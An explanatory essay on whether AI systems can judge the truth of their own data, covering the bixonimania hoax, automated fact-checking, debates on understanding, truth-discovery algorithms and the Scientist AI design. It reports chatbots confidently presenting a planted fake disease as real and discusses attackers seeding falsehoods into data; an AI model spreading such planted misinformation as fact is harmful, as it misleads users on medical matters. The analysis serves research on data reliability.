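# AI that can judge the truth of its own data: what narrow systems lack and when experts expect general AI

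## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with language learn from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web. These collections include textbooks and court records, but also rumours, propaganda, discarded medical theories and jokes. Nobody has labelled the sentences true or false. A common claim is that current systems cannot tell which sentences are true, that only a general AI would understand its data well enough to do so, and that general AI is still some way off. General AI here means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

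A 2024 hoax illustrates the problem. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot still described bixonimania to users as a rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

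### The argument in premises

The claim has no canonical statement. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. To judge truth in general, on any subject and not only where a table of answers exists, a system must understand what statements mean and the world they describe.
2. Such understanding takes a system complex enough to model both the world and the sources that report on it.
3. Narrow systems, which do one kind of task, have neither the understanding nor the complexity.
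4. So only a general AI could judge the truth of its own data.
5. General AI is distant, and therefore so is AI that can judge its own data.

The step to 4 is the weakest part of the argument. It works only if every system is either narrow or general, but a system might be competent at most things and unreliable at some. The words "in general" in premise 1 are also a problem, because no person can judge every claim. A cardiologist, for example, can say little about a disputed fourteenth-century will. An AI that matched human beings would therefore fail a standard that required it to judge any claim whatever. If the standard is instead what a careful generalist can do, premises 1 and 2 need evidence, because some of that work may take less understanding than it seems to.

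The claim also depends on what "understanding" means. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that handling symbols by rule is never enough for understanding. He imagined an English speaker locked in a room with books of Chinese symbols and English instructions for manipulating them. The person sends out replies good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker's without understanding any of them. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, note that decades of debate about the room have produced no agreed definition of understanding. If the word means an inner grasp that the person in the room lacks, no test of a system's answers could reveal it, and with good enough instructions that person might still sort true statements from false ones rather well. Experiments can address the version of the claim that treats understanding as the ability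 to see what follows from a statement and what it conflicts with.

### Fact-checkers' doubts, 2018 to 2021

The published statements closest to the claim come from work on automated fact-checking, which tries to have software verify what politicians and websites assert. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Congress that AI would be able to detect fake news within five to ten years. Marcus and Davis (2018), a cognitive scientist and a computer scientist, replied in the New York Times with *No, AI won't solve the fake news problem*. They thought automatic detection might be possible decades later, but only after several major advances, because software at the time relied on keywords and statistical links between word patterns and sources. A blog post in response, *AI and Fake News* (2018), partly agreed with both sides.

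Graves interviewed fact-checkers and computer scientists for *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, a Reuters Institute factsheet from the same year. He found that much of the human work required a kind of judgement and sensitivity to context that "remains far out of reach" for full automation. Software built by one interviewee, the computer scientist Andreas Vlachos, handled "Lesotho has a population of 2 million" reasonably well, because the sentence names a country, a property and a number. Such programs struggled with "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa", which requires comparing Lesotho with every other country on the continent. Mevan Babakar of the London fact-checking charity Full Fact also distinguished recognising that a sentence makes a claim from understanding the claim, which requires working out the places and years it refers to. Vlachos did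 not expect to match professional fact-checkers in "the next 5 or 10 years at least", the longer of which runs to 2028.

Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) came closest to premises 1 and 3 in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*. They wrote that software could check a claim that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, because official statistics cover it. Their more complex example was the claim that developers had rushed the COVID-19 vaccines and that the vaccines were still experimental. To check that, a fact-checker may have to interview experts, work out the framing and trace several sources. They thought all of this takes human-level intelligence, and wrote that verifying arbitrary claims "requires deep understanding of the real world that currently eludes AI".

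Nakov and colleagues drew on interviews that Full Fact held in early 2020 with fact-checking organisations around the world (24 by their count, 19 in the list printed in Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020)). Opinions on automation ranged from "the future" to "I can't imagine a world with it right now", and interviewees agreed only that machines would not replace human fact-checkers any time soon. Some thought that no machine would ever supply the intuition and creativity the work demands. The Greek group Ellinika Hoaxes gave satire as an example of what software misses. Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (July 2021) still described fully automated verification as "a (very!) long way from being useful".

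These judgements came from people who knew the software of their time well, and they predate ChatGPT. Some of the obstacles they named have nothing to do with understanding. The Philippine news site Rappler mentioned records on microfilm, and Factnameh, which covers Iran, described official data scattered across PDFs and pictures of pages. Chengkai Li, who helped create a claim-spotting program, told Graves that the big challenge was the lack of authoritative data. A general AI would face the same missing records. Some of the practical problems have also lasted. *Fact-Checking Automation*, a later study by Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche of Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab in the United States, found that results varied widely between newsrooms and that the tools were still difficult to fit into complex workflows.

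All this work was about software that checks public claims. Applying its conclusions to the data a system learns from is a further step, and not everyone takes it. Elon Musk, for example, plans to have the model Grok rewrite human knowledge and then to train on the result, which assumes that a model can already separate true information from false.

### Narrow and general AI

A narrow system does one kind of task and lacks competence at most others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A narrow system can check claims within its own field, as Full Fact's prototype does when it compares a simple numerical claim with public statistics, but it cannot go on to check a claim about vaccines. General AI, often called AGI, matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Bergmann and Downie define it more strictly, as human-level ability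 on any task, but report no consensus on the definition.

Language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, fit neither description well. Bergmann and Downie class nearly all current AI as narrow, and argue that the skills of the language model GPT-4 stay close to its main task of continuing a text. They also report the opposite view, held by the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that models able to discuss so many topics and perform so many tasks are already general. The International AI Safety Report, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarised in February 2026, describes models that fall in between, excelling in complex settings but failing at simple tasks such as counting objects. Premise 3 does not cover systems that are broad but uneven in this way.

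### How a language model learns and reads

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Engineers split a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, a measure of error, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* = 0.5. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, and repeats this across all the text.

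The formula has no term for truth. Training on the sentence "Blue light causes bixonimania" changes the weights by the same rule as training on "A virus causes measles", and each sentence's wording becomes more probable. The formula alone does not show whether a model can still learn to tell true statements from false ones as a by-product of predicting so much text.

In fine-tuning, developers train the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good human-written answers. This changes the weights again, so the choice of examples can affect the claims in the model's output as well as its style.

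A model can also use text in its context, without any change to its weights, as when a user pastes an article into a chat or a chatbot runs a web search and loads the results. Bixonimania could have reached chatbots through either training or context. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she planned the hoax around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining data, but she also mentions chatbots' live connection to the internet. The live connection is the more likely source, at least for the earliest answers, because developers usually need months to pretrain and release a new model. The first preprint went online on 26 April 2024, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, and Copilot and Gemini were already repeating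 the name that month.

### Three tasks under one name

"Judging the truth of its data" can mean three things. A system may judge data while learning from it, so that a joke preprint changes its weights less than a textbook does, or teaches it only that somebody wrote the preprint. It may judge a text it is given, as when a user shows a chatbot the preprint and asks whether the disease it describes is real. Or it may judge its own answers and detect when they lack solid support. One measure of this last ability is calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

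Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at another. In plain pretraining, a model has little room to judge its data as it learns, because the loss applies the same rule to every sentence, and people or other programs must do any selecting beforehand. A model might therefore absorb a falsehood in training and still recognise it as doubtful when reading it later.

Performance also depends on whether anything prompts the system to judge at all. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes how researchers gave leading language models fictional patient histories, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. The models often elaborated confidently on the invented item, but made far fewer such errors when the researchers added a one-line caution to the prompt. The caution supplied no medical knowledge, so ignorance can't fully explain the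 errors. However, it may have made the models question every unfamiliar term, which researchers could test by including some real but obscure conditions.

### Six abilities

Whichever task is at issue, judging truth draws on six abilities:

1. telling a claim from a fact;
2. weighing sources, including sources that copy each other;
3. testing a claim against other knowledge;
4. knowing when evidence is lacking;
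5. getting new evidence;
6. letting these verdicts govern what the system learns and keeps.

A system that processes the bixonimania preprint for the first time can store "bixonimania is an eye condition" or "a preprint by one Izgubljenovic says that bixonimania is an eye condition". The second version is a claim record, which is true even though the disease does not exist. It also keeps the source attached, so the system can change its verdict if it later receives new information about the source. Full Fact's Andrew Dudfield points out in Computing's *Scaling up fact checking* that the chain of sources may have several links, as when a newspaper reports that somebody said that somebody else said something.

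The next term is source reliability, the probability that what a source says is true. When several sources agree, the strength of their evidence also depends on how many of them are independent. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that the hoax eventually had five documents behind it: the two blog posts, the two preprints and a study in the medical journal *Cureus* that cited the disease as genuine and was later retracted by the journal. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the disease is real, and each document is four times as likely to appear if the disease is real as if it is not. Five independent documents would multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. But all five go back to one team, so they count as roughly one document, which raises the odds only to 4 to 100, a probability below 4%.

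Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal citation made the models treat the disease as more credible, as one would expect from a system that gives weight to journals without tracing their sources. Vlachos told Graves that the most dangerous misinformation comes from the sources we trust, and he wanted some models to ignore the source and assess the statement itself. That would have been enough in this case, because neither the author's university nor its city exists, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. If the hoax had used ordinary names, the check would have required knowing what physicians already know about discoloured eyelids.

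Even a system that missed every joke could have detected that the only evidence was a handful of recent pages, with no clinical record from before 2024. One AI tool instead told users that the condition affected one person in 90,000, according to Straight Arrow News. A chatbot with web access can find more evidence by looking up a university or searching older medical literature for a name, and a human fact-checker can also telephone an eye clinic.

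Finally, a system's verdict on its data has to last. In March 2026 the AI search service Perplexity was still presenting bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or fringe. A month later Straight Arrow News found that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT no longer brought it up. Google attributed the earlier answers to older models. But the journal *Nature* had exposed the hoax by then, and the systems may have adopted a verdict that people had reached. A system that reached its own verdict would have to carry it into training, by dropping the preprints or keeping them as a record of the hoax, and recognise the same story on other websites.

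## Theoretical arguments: what can be learned about truth from text

### The case that judging truth needs understanding

In December 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language cannot gain that understanding. Her example was "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower." To work out what "it" refers to, a reader must know that vehicles are objects that move and that one overtakes another by moving faster, facts that people rarely write down. Mitchell suggested that machines may first need the basic grasp of space, time and objects that some cognitive scientists say infants are born with.

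Mitchell's evidence came from the Winograd schema challenge, which uses pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. The winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, little better than guessing. Five years later, language models scored about 97% on one set, roughly the human level. Mitchell did not count this as understanding, because many of the sentences allowed a shortcut. "Sports car" tends to appear near "fast" in English text, so a program can work out that the sports car was "going faster" without knowing what overtaking is. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had already tried to remove such shortcuts in 2019 by collecting 44,000 new sentences and discarding those that a simple program solved too easily. Models that had matched people on the original sentences scored much lower on the new ones, but by late 2021 larger models had reached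 nearly 90%, against 94% for people. When a follow-up study required correct answers to both sentences of a pair, the models did much worse than people.

Mitchell is right that a test score alone can't show whether a model understands or has found a good shortcut. Her stronger claim, that text lacks the necessary knowledge, fits less well with the history she describes, since larger models trained on more text regained most of the score that earlier models had lost to the filter. The larger models may have found subtler shortcuts, but text may also contain a good deal of physics indirectly, because thousands of descriptions of overtaking, arriving late and crawling along behind a truck constrain what "slower" can mean.

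In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe text generation as a random walk from token to token that separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true from false. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to values, and find a gap between people and models at every stage. For example, people can notice their own uncertainty and suspend judgement, whereas a language model must always produce an output. They also argue that models rely on correlations where people reason from causes. In their view, more data and larger networks would not help, because scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity". They say that web search and other tools make the answers more convincing without giving the system an internal way to test a claim.

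They call the resulting condition Epistemia, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and users feel they know something although nobody has judged it. They add that Epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate, which weakens their argument as support for the common claim. If a system could sort true from false perfectly and still count as a case of Epistemia, the objection is to how it sorts them, and whether a narrow system can do so remains open.

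*What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Scientific American's former blog network, sets a similar standard. It distinguishes calculation from judgement, which requires a system to tell appearance from reality and to care about the difference. A person who seemed to see a coffee cup leap two inches into the air would not believe it, and would suspect that they had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. This is a good description of testing evidence against other knowledge, but caring may not be essential to it. A program that gave leaping cups a very low prior probability would also rate a jostled desk as the more likely explanation.

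### Understanding as performance

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reply in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, that we infer other people's understanding from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. In their view, a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. They sort the behavioural evidence into tiers, which Johnson summarises for the University of California as adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they held that leading language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that this was enough for general intelligence. If they are right, general AI has already arrived and premise 5 is false.

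In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous look-up table of stored replies could in principle pass any test conducted by keyboard, though nobody would call the table intelligent. He also thinks it reasonable to consider how a reply was produced. For example, knowing that a clever answer came from someone with a normal human brain and no phone is good evidence that the answer reflects intelligence.

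Maudlin's table refutes the idea that outputs define intelligence, but it is less of a problem for testing whether a system can judge truth. Whoever filled in the table would have had to judge every claim beforehand, so a table compiled in 2025 could contain a correct verdict on a rumour from 2026 only through luck or foresight. Testing a system on claims that arose after it was built therefore rules out simple storage, though not the kind of shortcuts Mitchell described.

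Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent answers but reject the comparison behind it. In their view, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a human who has a body, a history and a society of critics with a language model stripped of its search tools, its users and the organisations that deploy it. Individual people often mistake correlation for cause and fail to suspend judgement. Science is more reliable than its members because of written records, replication and hostile reviewers. Astronomers learn from telescopes, which perceive nothing, because they control how they use them and check the results. Cabitza and Colombo do not think that language models understand what they produce, but they argue for evaluating the whole practice, including the people and procedures that verify an answer. If they are right, premise 4 fails in another way, since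 a combination of narrow parts and human checkers might judge claims that no single part could.

The random-walk description is also weaker than it seems because, as Cabitza and Colombo point out, the probability of each token depends on the whole context, processed through many layers, and not on fixed links between words. Learning to predict text may also reward a model for tracking truth, because whether a statement is true often affects who writes it and what comes next. For example, newspapers print corrections, and textbooks contain few wrong sums. Finding out whether real models track truth for this reason requires experiments on their internal activations.

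### Checking the source and checking the content

In psychology, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms that protect them against misinformation from others. Some assess the source of testimony, and others assess its content.

A reliable source must have true information (competence) and intend to share it (benevolence). Both depend on the subject and the occasion. You might trust someone about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of trustworthiness, which they can form after seeing a face for a tenth of a second. People are also poor at detecting lies from behaviour, even after training.

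A claim can be suspect regardless of its source, as when a speaker contradicts herself. More often, the listener has to compare the claim with other beliefs to find a problem. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Since medical training takes years, you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, but you can't tell from the conflict alone which claim is wrong.

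Sperber and colleagues also separate understanding a message from accepting it. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had suggested that people believe first and doubt later. His participants read invented definitions, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false definitions as true. But people learn nothing of interest from being told that such a definition is false. When other researchers used sentences whose falsehood had consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Plain pretraining applies one rule to every sentence and has no separate step of acceptance, so it is closer to Gilbert's picture than to Sperber's.

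Some of these mechanisms appear early in childhood. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate in the past, and by four children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. This suggests that keeping track of who has been right requires far less than adult understanding, and a programmer can implement that part as arithmetic. It doesn't prove that a narrow machine could do what these children do, because a three-year-old is not a narrow system.

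### A worked example with four sources

Suppose three websites report a claim X and a laboratory denies it. Each website is right 80% of the time, the laboratory is right 95% of the time, and the reader initially gives X a probability of one half. Suppose also that errors are symmetric, so a website reports X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false. One website's report then multiplies the odds for X by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the laboratory's denial multiplies them by 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

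If the websites are independent, the odds for X are 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/19 = 64/19, a probability of 0.77. The laboratory would have to be right more than 98.5% of the time to outweigh all three. But if two of the websites copied the third, the three count as only one report, so the odds are 4/19 and the probability is 0.17. The reader should therefore believe X in the first case but not in the second, even though the reader sees the same four reports in both.

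If a reader initially thinks copying and independence are equally likely, the correct answer is 0.25, rather than 0.47, the halfway point between the two cases. The agreement is itself evidence of copying, because copies always agree and independent websites sometimes don't.

These calculations treat each report as a record that a source claimed X, and none of them uses the meaning of X. Scientist AI, a proposed AI design meant to explain what it observes, also treats reports this way. The calculations require knowing how reliable each source is and who copied whom, both of which a reader of the open web would have to estimate.

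### Why reports alone cannot settle truth

The obvious way to estimate reliability is to collect many reports and see which sources tend to be right. That requires knowing the truth, which is what the reader wanted to find out. It might seem that enough reports would resolve the circle, but for yes-or-no claims they cannot. Take any account of the world that fits the reports, swap true and false for every claim, and replace each source's reliability *r* with 1 − *r*. The new account fits exactly as well. For the four sources above:

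| | Account 1: X is true | Account 2: X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of each website | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability that a website reports X | 0.80 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| Reliability of the laboratory | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the laboratory denies X | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

Since both accounts give every possible report the same probability, a million more reports would not favour either. A prior belief in X, or in the laboratory, would favour one of them, but that belief has to come from outside the reports.

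Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, show how much can be learned in spite of this. They measure how strongly each pair of sources agrees across many questions. If errors are independent, the covariance between sources *i* and *j* is proportional to (2π*ᵢ* − 1)(2π*ⱼ* − 1), where π is a source's accuracy averaged over true and false claims. From all the pairs together, a program can work out every source's relative accuracy without any known answers. But it cannot tell whether the ranking runs from best to worst or from worst to best, because replacing each π with 1 − π flips the sign of both brackets and leaves their product unchanged. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most sources do better than chance.

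A weaker assumption is enough. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual choices for a standard model of crowd workers: every worker is right at least half the time, the average worker is, or one named worker is. Some starting point of this kind is necessary, and it can come from a proof or from direct observation, such as checking a few of a source's weather reports against a thermometer. A system can use these methods without general intelligence, and a generally intelligent system would still need them.

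Trusting the majority is the riskiest anchor for judging truth. *ALIVE* (2026), a paper on learning from several sources, proves that a source's rate of disagreement with the majority differs from its true error rate by at most *w*, the share of items that the majority gets wrong. Disagreement is therefore a fair guide to error when *w* is small, but it may be no guide when *w* is unknown. An error that every source shares produces no disagreement, and a correct minority can look like the one bad source.

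The swap depends on there being only two answers. If a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, independent mistakes tend to differ, so agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two sources are each right only 30% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and on some wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.049. So when they agree, they are right about 65% of the time, although each is usually wrong. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) likewise treats the independence of sources as equivalent to the assumption that true reports resemble each other more than false ones do. This inference relies on independence, which fails for popular misconceptions, where people make the same mistake, and for anything that spreads by copying.

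### Programs that estimate truth and trust together

Computer scientists have built programs on these principles since well before modern language models. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu presented in 2007, scored a website by the average confidence in the facts it provided, and scored a fact by the trustworthiness of the websites that provided it. It repeated the two calculations until the scores stopped changing. A team at Google applied a more elaborate version to much of the web, as Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe. In outline, it works as follows:

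1. Sixteen extraction programs turn sentences into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).
2. Every website starts with the same accuracy, *A* = 0.8.
3. For each item, such as Obama's nationality, the websites vote. A website's vote has weight ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)), where *n* is the number of possible wrong values. The program converts the totals into a probability for each value.
4. Each website's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it provides.
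5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the numbers settle, or for a fixed number of rounds.

In the paper's example, four web pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya. With *A* = 0.6 and *n* = 10, each vote weighs ln 15, or about 2.7, so the totals are 10.8 and 5.4. The probabilities are then 0.995 for USA and 0.004 for Kenya. In the next round, the two Kenya pages get lower accuracy estimates, so their votes count for less on every other subject too.

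The system also had to account for its own extraction errors, because the extraction programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. In the same example, counting every combination of page and program as a separate source gives twelve votes for each country. Dong and colleagues therefore added a second layer that estimates how reliable each extraction program is. Three of the five programs in the example mostly agree, so the model attributes many of the stray Kenya readings to errors by the other two.

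They ran this on 2.8 billion triples and scored 119 million web pages. To check the results, they sampled 100 websites with scores above 0.9, inspected ten facts from each, and judged 85 of the websites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, off-topic or misread by the programs, and none failed for stating falsehoods. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 gossip websites they checked, 14 were among the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

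When the team used Freebase, a database of accepted facts, to set the websites' starting accuracies instead of assuming 0.8 for every site, the average squared error in judging triples fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the labels for that test, so some of the improvement may come from the overlap.

These programs count against premise 3. Knowledge-Based Trust could not hold a conversation or explain what a nationality is, yet it judged sources and claims across millions of websites better than a measure of popularity would have. But it relied on people to design the list of properties that a triple could describe, and it could not assess a claim that fit none of them, such as the claim that developers had rushed the COVID-19 vaccines.

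The assumptions behind such programs also fail in some of the most important cases. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* notes that most methods give a source the same reliability on every subject, which would not distinguish Joan the expert from Joan the seller. Dong and colleagues could define a source more narrowly, such as one website's statements about dates of birth, but they could not detect copied content across billions of sources. Parisi and colleagues found that a small group of colluding sources leaves a distinct mathematical trace in the pattern of agreement, and that their method withstands such a group if it is small enough. When *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) compared twelve methods, none did significantly better than random guessing on data in which most sources were unreliable and each item had few conflicting values. Simple majority voting was only slightly less precise than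 the other methods, and between 9 and 120 times faster.

### What complexity can and cannot add

Premise 2 requires a system complex enough to model both the world and its sources. The programs above model each source with little more than one number and have almost no model of the world. A larger system has an advantage on claims that need background knowledge, such as the one about Gil's age. So the complexity needed depends on the claim, and there is no reason to expect a single threshold above which a system can judge every claim.

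Comparing all of a system's beliefs with each other and discarding whatever does not fit is computationally hard, however complex the system is. A set of *n* yes-or-no statements allows 2*ⁿ* combinations of true and false. For 300 statements, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good algorithms avoid trying every combination and often handle much larger sets. But checking statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" for consistency is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If the statements can also use "every" and "some" without restriction, no algorithm can decide consistency in every case, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936.

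People check new information against only some of their beliefs. Sperber and colleagues note that nobody can test it against their whole "mental encyclopaedia". Understanding a sentence already brings some related beliefs to mind, and the listener notices conflicts with those. Google's team also used an approximation, because the exact calculation was intractable. A general AI might choose more wisely which beliefs to compare, but it could still miss contradictions between distantly related beliefs.

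Even a complete consistency check would catch only some errors. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but a set of statements can be entirely false without containing a contradiction. For example, five documents about an invented disease can agree perfectly. How language models respond when false rules in their training data are coherent is an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments on it.

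### Disputes that need new measurements

Some disagreements persist because existing evidence does not settle them. Georgiev and Ivanov, in an abstract on the limits of general AI, argue from this that such a system would not be an "autonomous arbiter of truth". Their main example is quantum mechanics, whose predictions are extremely accurate but whose interpretation physicists still dispute. An AI could organise the arguments and find logical gaps in them, but it could not tell from existing texts which interpretation is correct if the decisive evidence does not yet exist.

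Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds between two theories change by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the evidence. If both assign the same probability to everything observed so far, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, whoever does the calculation. An intelligent judge can still help by noticing consequences others have missed, which show that existing data favour one theory, or by designing an experiment to distinguish them. Georgiev and Ivanov accept that AI connected to laboratory instruments can contribute to discoveries. Their objection applies to systems that work mainly from existing knowledge, and it would apply equally to a physicist who had access only to published work.

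Quantum mechanics is a harder case than they acknowledge. Some of its interpretations make the same predictions for every experiment anyone could perform, so new measurements would not decide between them either. Others, called collapse theories, predict slight departures from the standard results, including faint spontaneous radiation that physicists have looked for with detectors deep underground. An AI would need data from those detectors to judge collapse theories, just as physicists do.

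## Theoretical designs and limits: separating claims from facts and getting honest reports

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build a system named Scientist AI. LawZero's main concern is safety, because Bengio thinks that training models to imitate people and win their approval can give the models unintended goals. But Scientist AI is also the most explicit proposal for a system that treats its training data as evidence. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that if two theories fit every past observation equally well, the system should average over both and leave the question open. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a theoretical paper without experiments.

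Scientist AI would store most of its data as records that someone made a claim, which are true even when the claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of text claiming that the Earth is flat. Ordinary pretraining on that text would make a model more likely to repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI would mainly learn about the people who believe it.

### One claim from website to answer

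Scientist AI can treat any true-or-false sentence in ordinary language, mathematics or code as a variable with the value 1 or 0. Because it isn't limited to a fixed list of properties, as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust is, it could evaluate the claim that developers rushed the COVID-19 vaccines.

The first stage, contextualization, turns sources into records. A website's claim becomes something like "Website W stated in March 2021: developers rushed the COVID-19 vaccines", with the source, venue and date attached. The designers reserve factual form ("X is true") for direct measurements, the output of programs that somebody has run, proofs, and hypotheses. Infection counts from a vaccine trial might enter as measurements. The system stores "developers rushed the vaccines" as a hypothesis whose truth is unknown, separate from the record of W's claim.

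The second stage trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how probable each statement is given the data. For a question *y* in a context *x*, its target is the Bayesian posterior

*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*),

where *Dₙ* is the set of *n* records and *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The prior favours short causal explanations over long ones. A language model's loss falls when W's wording becomes more probable. The Predictor's loss should reach zero only when its answer to every question equals the posterior.

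The Predictor can answer directly or with help from the Explainer, a component that proposes hidden statements to account for the records. For W's claim, the Explainer might propose "developers skipped safety checks", "developers overlapped stages that usually follow one another" and "W's author distrusts drug companies". It must also include the claim itself, "developers rushed the vaccines". The Explainer chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. Suppose the Predictor gives skipped checks a probability of 5%. It rates "rushed" as 95% likely to be true if developers skipped checks and 20% likely otherwise, since some people use the word for any fast work. The answer is then 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20, or about 24%. Most of this comes from the ambiguity of "rushed" rather than doubts about the checks. The system can return the hidden statements along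 with the number, so a user could see this.

Finally, a guardrail determines whether the system releases the answer. The designers specify a harmful event, such as a large disease outbreak, and the Predictor estimates its probability *p* both if the system answers and if it does not. The guardrail withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a set threshold or more. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability from 1% to 3%, which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, but release one that raised it from 1% to 1.01%, which adds about 0.01. Because the guardrail tests only for harm, it would also release a false but harmless answer.

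### What the accuracy argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the explanations it can represent, and never on the effects of giving those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data, a poor prior, or too little computing power to approximate the posterior well.

The paper proves that overconfident answers, such as one above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, become rare with enough training. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Calculating the exact posterior is usually infeasible, and the paper does not estimate how large the error would be with realistic amounts of data and computing power.

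Another assumption is that variables take on their intended meanings. The variable "developers rushed the vaccines" is supposed to track what developers did, but it could end up tracking what a certain kind of website says about them. Bengio and colleagues expect it to track what developers did because that explains the data more economically. Facts usually cause beliefs, and a single fact can account for reports in many places and languages, whereas explaining each report separately takes a longer description. This argument is weakest for popular misconceptions, since one early error that was then copied is also a short explanation for thousands of reports. In those cases, measurements are needed to tie the variable to the facts, because reports alone cannot. Bengio and colleagues present this assumption as a premise for others to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives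 consistent answers across paraphrases and translations.

The design partly supports premise 2 of the common claim, because the Predictor has to model both the world and its sources, and needs roughly the command of language that current models have. But it does not have to plan, act or pursue goals, and LawZero deliberately limits those abilities. A working Predictor would cover almost every subject but could not do much of what people do, so it would be neither narrow nor general in the usual sense.

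The mathematics also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the system. The system would treat a planted falsehood as one more claim and weigh the possibility that it is true against other explanations, such as that its author was lying. An attacker who distorted much of the data, or the program that sorts it, might still succeed. The paper does not guarantee that the system would find the right answer on moral claims, though the system can always record who holds which view.

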